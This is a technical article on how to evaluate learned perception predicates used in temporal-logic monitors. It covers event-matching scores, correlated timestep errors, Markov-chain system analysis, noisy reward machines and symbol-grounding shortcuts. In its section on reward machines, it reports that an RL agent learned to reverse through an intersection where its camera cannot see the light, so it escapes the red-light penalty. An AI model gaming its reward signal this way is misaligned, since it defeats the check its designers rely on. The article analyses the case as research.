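The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. The 15 DROID recordings give a lower bound of 82% on how often the monitor accepts runs that contain a grasp and a release. None of the tested runs lacked a release, so the lower bound on how often the monitor rejects such runs is zero. To show with the same confidence that a monitor rejects at least 95% of violating runs, an evaluator needs to test it on 59 of them, and it must reject them all.

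### Matching events instead of frames

A single verdict per run is too coarse if a robot picks up 20 objects in one recording. Evaluators can instead treat each unbroken stretch of "true" as an event and compare the predicted events with the real ones. Researchers who look for faults in machine data or divide videos into actions have used event-based scores for years, but some of these scores have serious flaws.

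The best-known flaw is in point adjustment, long a standard step in detecting anomalies in time series. If a detector flags any point of a real event, the evaluator counts every point of that event as detected before computing F1. Suppose a 1,000-frame recording contains one grasp of 100 frames, and a predicate ignores the image and is true on a random 5% of frames. It will typically be true on 5 frames of the grasp and 45 others:

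| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| After point adjustment | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The adjustment favours random scores because the chance of at least one hit in 100 frames is over 99%. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and in experiments that random scores can match the best published methods after this adjustment.

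*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes several fixes. One gives credit only if the detection comes within the first k steps of the event. With k = 10, the random predicate's chance of credit falls to 40%. Another requires the detector to find a minimum percentage of the event. If any warning during an event is enough, the paper recommends a composite score that combines the share of events detected with ordinary frame precision. The random predicate scores only 0.18 because its precision stays at 0.10.

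Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, give partial credit. The recall for one real event is

α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap

"Existence" is 1 if the prediction covers any part of the event. "Overlap" is the share of the event it covers, and the evaluator can give early or late steps more weight. "Cardinality" is 1 for a single predicted stretch and typically 1/x for x separate stretches. The weight α sets how much existence counts.

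Suppose a robot is at its goal from step 60 to step 69 and the predicate is true from 63 to 69. With α = 0 and equal weights, recall is 0.70. If the weights fall steadily from 10 for the first step to 1 for the last, recall is 28/55, or 0.51. If the predicate instead misses only step 65, it covers 90% of the event but in two pieces, so recall with equal weights is 0.45. This penalty is sensible if a monitor would report the gap as a dropped object, but far too harsh if the predicate is only used to check that the robot arrived. The corresponding precision should be reported alongside recall. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which a detector that flags only the first step of an event and one that flags only the last both get a precision of 1.

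*Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection* (2016) introduced a segmental F1 score for dividing videos into actions. A predicted segment counts as correct if its overlap with a real one, divided by the total span of the two, exceeds a threshold. Small shifts therefore don't lower the score, but splitting one action into many does. In the example with steps 63 to 69, the overlap ratio is 0.7, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.75. For a 100-frame grasp, the same three-frame delay gives a ratio of 0.97. A tolerance that grows with the length of the event is a poor choice when the robot acts on the first frame. A fixed tolerance in frames or seconds is safer.

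*Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022) describes the edit score, which measures whether segments occur in the right order, regardless of their length. To compute it, count the fewest segments that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the number of segments in the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. If the true sequence is open, held, open, and the predicate briefly switches to open during the carry, the predicted sequence has five segments and takes two edits to correct. The score is then 1 − 2/5, or 60%, even if 99% of the frames are right. But a predicate that is true for only one frame of a 50-frame grasp scores 100%, so the edit score should be paired with a measure of timing.

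### Measuring the delay

An average delay can be misleading because early and late detections cancel out. A detection 55 steps early and another 55 steps late average to zero. The delay also depends on which detection the evaluator uses. In the 100-step run, the first "true" comes 55 steps early, while the detection that matches the real arrival has no delay. For a monitor that acts on its first detection, the 55-step figure is the relevant one.

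Missed events have no delay, so a predicate that detects only the easy events looks better if the delay statistic leaves out the missed ones. Liu and colleagues measure how accurately a model locates the start of a failure, and they assign the largest error possible in that run if the model's estimates never fall. It is simpler to report the share of missed events, the number of false alarms per hour and the median absolute delay of the matched events, all at one tolerance fixed in advance.

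Choosing the settings after looking at the test results can inflate even the better scores. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested random detectors on 250 time series and counted how often they came within 10% of the best real detector's score. With one attempt, they did so on 4% of the series when scored by area under the ROC curve and on 2% when scored by area under the precision–recall curve. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the shares rose to 60% and 8%. An evaluator who tries 41 combinations of encoder, reference images and tolerance on the same test runs and publishes the best result gets a similar boost.

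## How do timestep errors add up in a temporal specification?

A robot drives for 100 steps and never touches an obstacle. Its predicate "at the obstacle" has a false-positive rate f of 1%, so it is right on about 99% of these steps. Under the specification "always avoid the obstacle", a single false positive makes the final verdict wrong. The number of safe runs that end with a false alarm depends on how the errors are spread across runs.

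If the errors are independent, the predicate gets all n steps right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the share of safe runs with a false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If the errors are perfectly correlated within a run, the predicate is wrong on every step of a run or on none. One run in 100 then has false positives on all 100 steps, so only 1% of safe runs raise a false alarm. A third predicate might make exactly one false positive in every run, which also makes it right on 99% of steps, but every run raises a false alarm. A frame accuracy of 99% is therefore compatible with any false-alarm rate from 1% to 100%, because it doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed across runs.

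### One error is enough, or all of them are needed

"Eventually at the goal" has the same problem in runs that never reach the goal, since one false positive makes the verdict "true". But if the robot spends five steps at the goal, the predicate has to miss all five for the verdict to be wrong. With a miss rate q and a visit of m steps, the probability of missing every step is qᵐ if errors are independent and q if they are perfectly correlated.

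The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout. For the missed visits, it assumes no false positives elsewhere in the run.

| Specification | What really happens | Verdict is wrong after | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid | Robot stays clear for 100 steps | One false positive | 63% | 1% |
| Eventually at the goal | Robot doesn't arrive in 100 steps | One false positive | 63% | 1% |
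| Always holding | Robot holds the object for 100 steps | One miss | 63% | 1% |
| Always avoid | Robot is at the obstacle for 5 steps | Five misses | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Eventually at the goal | Robot is at the goal for 5 steps | Five misses | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Correlation between timestep errors makes false alarms rarer but missed events far more common. An engineer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate how often an "always avoid" monitor raises false alarms and, more dangerously, underestimate how often it misses collisions.

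The ten invented car runs used earlier to illustrate resampling show how large the second mistake can be. The predicate missed 8 of the 48 frames at the goal, a miss rate of one in six. If its errors were independent, it would miss an entire eight-frame visit about once in 1.7 million visits. All eight misses actually fell in the same visit, so it missed one visit in six.

### Errors that come in bursts

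Independence is an especially poor assumption for video. Suppose the 100 steps are ten seconds of video at ten frames per second. At 100 frames per second, the same drive has 1,000 steps, and the formula for independent errors gives a false-alarm rate of 99.996% instead of 63%, even though the robot and the predicate are the same. The extra frames mostly repeat errors that the predicate was already making.

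A simple model of this has one additional parameter, the probability c that an error on one step continues on the next. The average burst of errors then lasts 1/(1 − c) steps. To keep the overall error rate at f, a new burst must begin after a correct step with probability

a = f(1 − c) / (1 − f)

and the share of safe runs with a false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

For f = 1% and n = 100, this gives:

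| Average burst | Independent errors | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs with a false alarm | 63% | 40% | 10% | 3% |

Burst length also determines how much filtering helps. Many monitors raise an alarm only after two positive steps in a row. With independent errors, this rule reduces the false-alarm rate from 63% to about 1%. With ten-step bursts, it only reduces the rate from 10% to about 9%, because nearly every burst lasts at least two steps.

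### From a confusion matrix to a whole run

Most systems act on a predicate's answers, so an error also changes what happens next. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, include this effect. In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a pavement beside cell 57. On the pavement there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. The method has four steps:

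1. Turn the confusion matrix into probabilities by dividing each count by the number of images of that true class. In the example, the classifier labels a real pedestrian "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.
2. Fix what is really on the pavement. For each state of the car (its cell and speed) and each possible label, look up the state to which the controller would take the car next.
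3. Give that transition the probability of the label, and add the probabilities if several labels lead to the same next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.
4. Use a model checker, a program that analyses such chains, to add up the probabilities of all paths that satisfy the specification.

The car can change its speed by one unit per step. It slows down when the label is "object", speeds up when it is "empty", and follows a planned stop when it is "pedestrian". If its top speed is 1, it can stop within one step, so only the last label before cell 56 matters. The probability that it stops for a real pedestrian should then be 10/15, or 67%.

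A car that starts at speed 10 has to brake on every step, because it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells before it stops. One "empty" label along the way makes it overshoot. It therefore needs "pedestrian" or "object" on each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" on the tenth:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

With the same classifier, the chance of stopping is 67% at low speed and 9% at high speed. (The paper prints the high-speed result as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

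The classifier's recall for pedestrians is 67%. This equals the probability of stopping at low speed, but the probability at high speed also depends on how the classifier labels the pedestrians it misses. If it labelled them all "object", the fast car would still brake in time and would stop with probability 67%. If it labelled them all "empty", the probability would be (10/15)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall for a car with a top speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop both when there was a pedestrian and when there was none. They conclude that maximising recall, the usual choice for safety, is not always the best way to satisfy the requirements. This is partly because their requirements treat an unnecessary stop as a violation. Their calculation doesn't compare the harm of the two failures, so someone who considers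 hitting a pedestrian much worse than stopping unnecessarily could still reasonably choose high recall.

### What the Markov chain assumes

The method multiplies one entry of the confusion matrix per step, as if the classifier chose each label independently of the previous one. Badithela and colleagues don't list this assumption, but it strongly affects the results. In their example, the pedestrian or object never moves, so a real classifier would see much the same scene ten times and might well make the same mistake each time.

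The fast car's results would look very different if the classifier repeated its first label on every step:

| On the pavement | What the car does | New label drawn each step | Same label every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Stops, as it should | 9% | 67% |
| Nothing | Stops, as it shouldn't | 1 in 98,000 | 20% |

The independence assumption makes the car look much worse at stopping for pedestrians and much better at ignoring an empty pavement, so the resulting estimates aren't reliably cautious.

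*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a real neural network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft on a taxiway is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The researchers computed confusion matrices from 11,108 images and used the Markov chain to find the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. They also calculated confidence intervals for these probabilities to account for the limited number of test images.

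One stated assumption is that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, which rules out a change in the weather between testing and use. A second assumption in the chain is that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. The confidence intervals don't cover this assumption, and a larger test set would narrow them without making the errors any more independent.

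The same independence assumption affects a safeguard in their model. A check accepts 82.1% of images, and if it rejects one, the system takes another picture. If rejections were independent, the check would reject three images in a row only 0.6% of the time. But if glare from a low sun causes the first rejection, the next two pictures will probably fail as well, and the rate of three rejections in a row could be close to 18%.

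### Digging twice in the same place

Correlated errors still cause problems when a system keeps a probability instead of a true-or-false answer. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) demonstrates this with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. A reward machine, a small state machine that tracks progress through a task, records whether the robot has found gold. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like it, so it can only estimate the probability that each cell contains gold.

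Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. Its belief that it now has gold should be 0.3. If it digs there again and treats the second dig as independent, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. After k digs it is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

which reaches 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. But a cell either contains gold or doesn't, and every dig there has the same result. The correct belief is 0.3 however often the robot digs. This is the formula for false alarms under independence, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, with f = 0.3.

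Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking progress through a task:

- The "naive" method converts each answer to true or false and keeps a single estimate of the reward machine's state.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state and treats every answer as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling predicts those probabilities from the whole history, so it can learn that some answers are linked.

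They trained agents with each method in several simulated environments. In one, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and is penalised later if it ran a red light. In another, a cleaning robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done but can't see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen.

| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Does the chores |
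| Independent belief updating | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Wanders around outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several different cells | Waits for green | Does the chores |

The naive driver has only a forward-facing camera, so it reverses through the intersection, where it can't see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely answer to "did I run a red light?" is "no", and the method records that as a fact. This would happen even if the predicate's probability were perfectly accurate, because the error comes from rounding that probability to "no".

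In the kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, shows that independent belief updating raises the estimated probability to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps outside. After ten steps, the estimate is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, while the true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 4%. The naive method happens to do well here because it rounds one in three down to "not done", so the robot goes in to check.

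Independent belief updating has another flaw, which more accurate probabilities can't fix. Suppose a property is equally likely to be true or false, and stays that way throughout a run. The first observation gives no information about the property, so the method assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the property has been true at some point". The second observation proves that the property is false and always was. The belief should fall to 0, but the reward machine has no transition back from "has been true", so the belief stays at 0.5 or higher.

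Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with access to the true labels, but it needs a new model for every task and training runs labelled with the reward machine's true state. The other two methods can use a general-purpose model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no training for this task, labelled the traffic-light images nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier. A better labeller would make fewer errors, but these two methods would still mishandle the ones that remain.

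### Reward machines under noisy labels in 2026

The most recent work on this problem, which Parać and colleagues published in autumn 2026, still uses independent belief updating. Their system learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. It follows *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) in combining each sensor's error rates with the base rate of the event. In the office example, 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not one is present. Because coffee machines are so rare, a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct.

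Parac and colleagues acknowledge that this belief can grow without new information. If the agent walks into a wall and stays in the same cell, repeated detections raise its belief from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

The correct belief after a second detection depends on the cause of the sensor's errors. If something permanent in the cell causes the same sensor error every time, the belief should remain at 0.65. If the errors are random and independent, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.995. The system's 0.88 is wrong in both cases. With random errors, a detection followed by a non-detection should lower the belief to about 0.02, but the system would leave it at 0.65. Independent belief updating assumes that the coffee machine's presence is decided anew at each step, which is different from assuming that sensor errors are independent.

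This had little practical effect in the experiments, where agents with learned reward machines mostly performed about as well as agents with handcrafted ones. That may not hold for tasks like the gold mine, where an agent can raise its belief by repeating a useless action.

Two of their other experiments do show errors accumulating. In one, the agent had to fetch coffee and take it to the office, with several noisy sensors. At each step, the sensors had a small chance of falsely reporting both events at once, which would make the handcrafted reward machine jump straight to "task complete". These chances added up over a long episode and could end it early. The learned reward machine accumulated errors more slowly and outperformed the handcrafted one, even though the handcrafted one described the task correctly. A correct specification may therefore be a poor choice when its predicates are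 noisy.

The other experiment had the agent visit several locations in order, with sensors at 80% confidence. Agents did well with up to three locations, got worse at four and mostly failed at five. The paper attributes this to error-free examples becoming exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all of them are right in 51% of runs with three locations and 33% with five. That decline is much more gradual than the drop in performance, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. False detections between locations would make error-free examples even rarer.

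### Measuring how errors cluster

An evaluator with labelled runs can measure the correlation between timestep errors instead of assuming it. False positives and misses need separate analyses because clustering of errors has opposite effects on them. Suppose a test contains 50 safe runs of 100 steps each, with 50 false positives in total, so the false positive rate per timestep, f, is 1%.

The most useful number is the share of safe runs with at least one false positive. If errors were independent, about 63% of the safe runs, or 32, would have one. If only five do, the errors are heavily clustered. Calculating this share requires no model of the errors, and it directly measures how often "always avoid" would be wrongly reported as violated in safe runs of that length.

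To predict the result for longer runs, the evaluator can count how often one false positive follows another. If another follows 45 of the 50 false positives, c is 0.9 and the average burst lasts ten steps. The burst formula predicts false alarms in 10% of the 100-step runs, which matches the five runs observed. For runs of 1,000 steps, it predicts 64%.

The burst formula can fail when some runs are much worse than others, for example because of the lighting. Comparing error counts across runs reveals this. With m steps per run, the variance of these counts is

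m f(1 − f) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between errors on two steps of the same run. If five runs have ten false positives each and the other 45 have none, the variance is 9, compared with 0.99 for independent errors. Solving for ρ gives 0.08. This is far below the correlation between neighbouring steps, about 0.9, because most pairs of steps in a run are far apart. Even so, the 5,000 steps are worth only about 550 independent ones. The estimate of c is weaker than the number of frames suggests, since it comes from just five bursts.

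It also helps to separate isolated errors from persistent ones, because filtering can remove isolated errors, but a persistent error requires a better predicate or another sensor. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a momentary miss as a drop in the detector's score on one frame when the frames before and after score at least 0.5. For a true-or-false predicate, the equivalent is one wrong frame between two correct ones.

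*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much the distinction matters when tracking cars. In one recording, a laser-based detector missed a car for three steps and then detected it again, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the misses, the tracker's estimated probability that the car existed was 99.9%. If the tracker assumed an independent 5% chance of a miss on each step, this estimate would fall to 11%. If it modelled misses as persistent, with the car switching between detectable and not detectable, the estimate would still be 87.5%. Modelling misses as persistent improved tracking with all three detectors tested in the paper.

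Labelled video can show that errors cluster, but it often can't show why. Repeating a scene helps identify the cause. If the evaluator puts the same cup in the same place ten times and the predicate is wrong every time, something about the scene is causing the error, and more frames of it will not help. If the predicate is wrong only once, the cause is probably random noise, which combining several frames should reduce.

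The test runs should also come from the controller that will use the predicate, because a trained agent may seek out situations where an error benefits it. Few ordinary drivers reverse through an intersection, but the naive agent learned to do it because it was faster. Training can also lead an agent to avoid errors. In another environment that Li and colleagues tested, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the predicates were least certain near the distance that counted as touching. The agents learned to drive closer, where the predicates were reliable. All three methods led to good behaviour there, although the naive method and independent belief updating had tracked the task poorly when the car drove at random.

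## Can every trajectory verdict be right while the predicates are wrong?

An agent walks around a grid that contains a pickaxe, a lava cell, a door and a gem. Its task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order. At each step, a trained network takes an image of the grid and outputs one of five symbols for the agent's cell: "pickaxe", "lava", "door", "gem" or "empty". The symbols are equivalent to five learned predicates, exactly one of which is true at each step.

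Suppose the network has learned to output "lava" at the pickaxe, "door" at the lava and "pickaxe" at the door. A run still produces all three symbols exactly when it visits all three places, so the verdict on "visit all three" is right after every step of every possible run.

Take a run of 100 steps, with 90 on empty cells, four at the gem and two at each of the three places. The predicate "at the lava" misses both lava steps and is wrongly true at both pickaxe steps:

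| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Timestep agreement of "at the lava" | 96% |
| Precision and recall of "at the lava" | 0 and 0 |
| Prefix-verdict agreement for the task | 100% |
| Trajectory agreement for the task | 100% |

Adding violating runs would have exposed the nearly always true "release" predicate, but it would not help here. By Kapoor and colleagues' definition, "visit all three" over the learned predicates corresponds semantically to its ground-truth counterpart, because the two hold on exactly the same prefixes. Yet none of the three learned predicates corresponds to its own counterpart, so semantic correspondence of a whole specification doesn't imply correspondence of its predicates.

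If the predicates are used only for this task, the wrong names do no harm. But if an engineer reuses the predicates for the rule "never enter the lava", the agent will avoid the pickaxe and walk into the lava.

### Reasoning shortcuts and ungroundable symbols

The grid task comes from *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), which trains agents that are given the task as a formula but not which images its symbols stand for. Connecting each symbol to its images is called grounding. Let P be the set of symbols, φ the specification, and α a function from P to P that maps each true symbol to the symbol the network outputs. Applying α to every step of a run x gives the renamed run α(x).

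- The mapping α is a *reasoning shortcut* on a set of runs if it changes at least one symbol and φ(α(x)) = φ(x) for every run x in the set.
- It is an *unremovable* reasoning shortcut if this holds for every possible run, so that no amount of further data can rule it out.
- A symbol is *ungroundable* through φ if some mapping changes that symbol and leaves φ logically equivalent.

A mapping can also send two symbols to the same name. In the grid task, a network that outputs "empty" both at the gem and on empty cells gets every verdict right.

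*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts more broadly, for systems in which several predicates can be true at once. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations of these predicates mean "stop" and one means "go". If the network can mistake any combination for any other, 3³ × 1¹ = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings always give the right decision, but only one of the 27 has the right meanings. In general, M combinations that lead to the same verdict multiply the count by M^M. A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights drives correctly under this rule. But if its network is reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, because the network mistakes them for red lights.

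### Why 24 mappings fit the visiting task

Five symbols allow 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings. Under "visit all three", a run that visits only the pickaxe, the lava and the door has the verdict "true", so the network must output all three required names on that run. A mapping that fits this task can therefore only permute those names, which it can do in 3! = 6 ways.

The network must not give the gem or the empty cell any of the three names. If it outputs "door" at the gem, for example, a run that visits the pickaxe, the lava and the gem wrongly counts as complete. But it can call each of the two either "gem" or "empty", which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. The total is 6 × 4 = 24 mappings, including the correct one, and all five symbols are ungroundable.

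Umili and colleagues counted the mappings for eight tasks with a program. The same reasoning reproduces each of their counts:

| Task (five symbols, one per step) | Calculation | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2! × 3³ | 54 |
| Visit a, b and c | 3! × 2² | 24 |
| Visit a, then b | 1 × 3³ | 27 |
| Visit a, then b, and c at any time | 1 × 2² | 4 |
| Visit a and b, never c | 2! × 1 × 2² | 8 |
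| Visit a and b, never c or d | 2! × 2² × 1 | 8 |
| Visit a, then b, never c | 1 × 1 × 2² | 4 |
| Visit a, then b, never c or d | 1 × 2² × 1 | 4 |

The first four tasks average 27.3 mappings, and the last four, which include something to avoid, average 6. Umili and colleagues consider even 27.3 low compared with 3,125, and take this as a sign that the tasks are suitable for learning what the symbols mean.

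The number of mappings can be misleading, though, because it doesn't separate harmful mix-ups from harmless ones. "Visit a, then b" has 27 mappings, but all of them name a and b correctly and differ only in the three symbols the task never uses. "Visit a, b and c" has fewer, but it doesn't determine which required place is a, which is b and which is c. An evaluator should therefore identify the ungroundable symbols as well as count the mappings.

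Fixing the complete order, as in "pickaxe, then lava, then door", also leaves 4 mappings, because the three places must keep their names and only the gem and the empty cell remain ambiguous. A weaker requirement has the same effect (fourth row of the table). If the pickaxe must come before the door but the lava can come at any time, only the correct permutation fits.

### An algorithm for finding the mappings

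For more complicated specifications, counting by hand is impractical. The obvious program goes through all 3,125 mappings and checks whether the renamed specification is logically equivalent to the original. Umili and colleagues found a faster method. It first converts the specification into a state machine, which in the visiting task has eight states, one for each set of places already visited. It then proceeds as follows:

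1. Start with every mapping, and give each one the five possible runs of length one.
2. For each run, compare the verdicts on the original and the renamed version. Discard the mapping if they differ.
3. Extend the runs of the surviving mappings by one symbol. Skip a run if both versions have reached a state that nothing can change, and skip a symbol if it changes the state of neither version.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to extend. The surviving mappings are the correct one and the unremovable shortcuts.

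The rotated mapping gives the correct verdict on every run. A mapping that only misnames the gem as "door" gives correct verdicts on runs of length one and two, because two steps can't complete the task. It gives the wrong verdict on "pickaxe, lava, gem", where the true verdict is "not yet" but the renamed run counts as complete.

For the three-place visit, this took about one second, compared with eleven minutes for the obvious program. Speed matters because the number of mappings grows quickly with the number of symbols, reaching 16.8 million with eight.

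The agents in the paper learned the symbols from rewards. A reward only at the end of the task carried too little information, so the agents also received rewards for partial progress, based on how many steps remained. In the visiting task, this reward depends only on how many of the three places the agent has visited, so it doesn't favour any of the 24 mappings. When the agents received their position as coordinates, they earned almost as much as agents with perfect labels. But an agent with rotated names would have earned the same, so the rewards don't show whether the symbols were correct.

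### High sequence accuracy with almost no correct symbols

Predicate accuracy can be low while verdicts are good even without a reasoning shortcut. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of digit or clothing images. Each step in a sequence had three images side by side, and the only label was whether the whole sequence satisfied a temporal specification. The networks had to work out the class of each image from these labels alone.

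To train a network through a temporal formula, the formula has to accept values between 0 and 1. The researchers compared three ways of doing this. Under the Gödel semantics, "and" takes the smallest value, so "always" over the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.5. Under the product semantics, "and" multiplies them, which gives 0.36. The third option, the Łukasiewicz semantics, adds values up and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With eight classes, where a random guess identifies 12.5% of images, the results were:

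| Semantics | Sequences judged correctly | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 87.7% | 37.6% |
| Gödel | 86.2% | 19.9% |

The first and last rows differ by about ten percentage points for sequences and almost seventy for images. The paper doesn't report what share of sequences satisfied the specification, but several of its other details suggest that 86% is a poor score.

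One is a four-class specification, which the paper prints in full. Whenever class 0 appears in the first stream of images, class 1 must appear in the second stream at that step or later. Once class 2 appears in the second stream or class 3 in the third, class 3 must not appear in the first stream at that step or later. The researchers drew every image class at random and varied the length from 2 to 10 steps. About 20% of these sequences satisfy the specification, so always answering "violated" would score about 80%. On digits, the Gödel version scored 87.2%.

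The eight-class specifications don't appear in full, but ordinary neural networks trained without access to them scored between 82.5% and 90.6% on sequences while classifying only 15.5% to 21.0% of the images correctly. A model can therefore score 86.2% on sequences without learning what the symbols mean.

The clearest evidence comes from a separate experiment with longer sequences, where the researchers chose specifications to balance the two verdicts as evenly as possible. With eight classes, sequence accuracy was only 50% to 57% under the Gödel semantics but 93% to 95% under the product semantics. Most of the apparent success on the shorter sequences probably came from their uneven base rate.

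Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to how each semantics passes on the training signal. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, raising the first value to 1 leaves the Gödel result at 0.5 but increases the product from 0.36 to 0.40. Under the Gödel semantics, the network therefore learns from only one image in each sequence. The explanation is plausible because the product version learned most of the classes from the same specifications and labels. If the specifications had allowed the classes to swap names freely, the product version should often have learned them under the wrong names too.

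So the Gödel networks failed to learn the classes even though the data contained enough information to learn them. In the visiting task, even a perfectly trained network can assign the wrong names. More balanced test sequences would reveal the failure to learn but not the wrong names.

### Legal routes from a wrong map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case of good step-by-step results with a wrong underlying state. The researchers trained language-model-style networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal turn at the current junction. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that don't exist, and the networks often proposed impossible routes when forced to detour.

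Their test compares continuations instead of single steps. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same further turns, and two that end at different junctions should eventually allow different ones. A similar test applies to a monitor. If two runs have visited the same places, every continuation should lead to the same verdict on both.

This would expose a monitor that loses track of its progress, but the network with rotated names would pass. By definition, an unremovable shortcut gives the right verdict on every run and every continuation of it, so detecting one requires information beyond the verdicts.

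### When verdicts are enough to determine meanings

Under some conditions, correct verdicts do guarantee correct predicates. Marconato and colleagues set out a theorem from 2025 with four main conditions:

- The image determines which symbols are true. This fails for the contents of an opaque bottle.
- The symbols determine the verdict.
- No wrong mapping fits the specification on the runs that occur.
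- A model that hedges between two readings with different verdicts can't be as certain of a verdict as one that commits to a single reading.

Any model that then fits the verdicts perfectly, given unlimited data, has the right meanings. The last condition holds for methods that calculate with exact probabilities. It ensures that dividing probability between two mappings isn't a separate way for a network to get perfect verdicts, so an evaluator only has to count the definite mappings, as in the visiting task.

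The theorem also implies that changing the reasoning method won't remove these shortcuts, because all methods that apply the specification correctly to definite symbols share them. The choice of semantics made a large difference for Andreoni and colleagues because it affected whether training found a good solution, whereas the theorem assumes that training finds one.

Another result in their overview, a 2023 bound by Kaifu Wang and co-authors, allows for imperfect verdicts. It applies if one network labels each of k inputs separately and repeating one symbol k times always gives a different verdict from repeating another. The symbol error rate is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the verdict error rate. The root appears because, in the worst case, a misread symbol changes the verdict only if the same mistake occurs in all k places, which is rare.

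The condition holds for the sum of two handwritten digits, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different results. It fails completely for the visiting task, because a run that stays in one kind of cell never visits all three places. It must also fail for any true-or-false verdict with more than two symbols, because there are only two possible verdicts. Even where the condition holds, the bound is weak for long runs. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and the proportionality constant is 1, the bound limits the symbol error to 10% for k = 2 but only to 63% for k = 10.

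A quick check for ambiguity is to swap two symbols in the specification and see whether its meaning changes. Marconato and colleagues report that Takemura and co-authors (2026) proved a version of this check to be necessary but not sufficient for ruling out ambiguity. For example, in a variant of the visiting task, the agent must visit the pickaxe, lava and door in that order but can start anywhere in the cycle, so "door, pickaxe, lava" is also allowed. Swapping any two names changes which runs succeed, but rotating all three does not, so each place can still have any of the three names.

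### Three remedies on the visiting task

An engineer can remove shortcuts by labelling some images, training the same predicates on several specifications, or adding a constraint that treats the symbols differently. The table shows how many of the 24 mappings would remain after each remedy.

| Change to "visit all three, in any order" | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Label images of the pickaxe | 8 |
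| Label images of the pickaxe and the lava | 4 |
| Label images of the pickaxe, the lava, the gem and empty cells | 1 |
| Add the task "never visit any of the three" | 24 |
| Add the task "visit the pickaxe and the door, never the lava" | 8 |
| Add the task "visit the pickaxe, then the door" | 4 |
| Add the tasks "visit the pickaxe, then the door" and "visit the gem" | 1 |
| Require the order pickaxe, lava, door | 4 |

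Labels for two of the three places identify the third by elimination, but this doesn't work for the gem and the empty cell, because the network can give them the same name.

A second specification helps only if it breaks a symmetry of the first. "Never visit any of the three" treats the three places alike, so adding it rules out no mappings. "Visit the pickaxe, then the door" has 27 mappings of its own, but it fixes the names of the pickaxe and the door, and "visit all three" then fixes the name of the lava.

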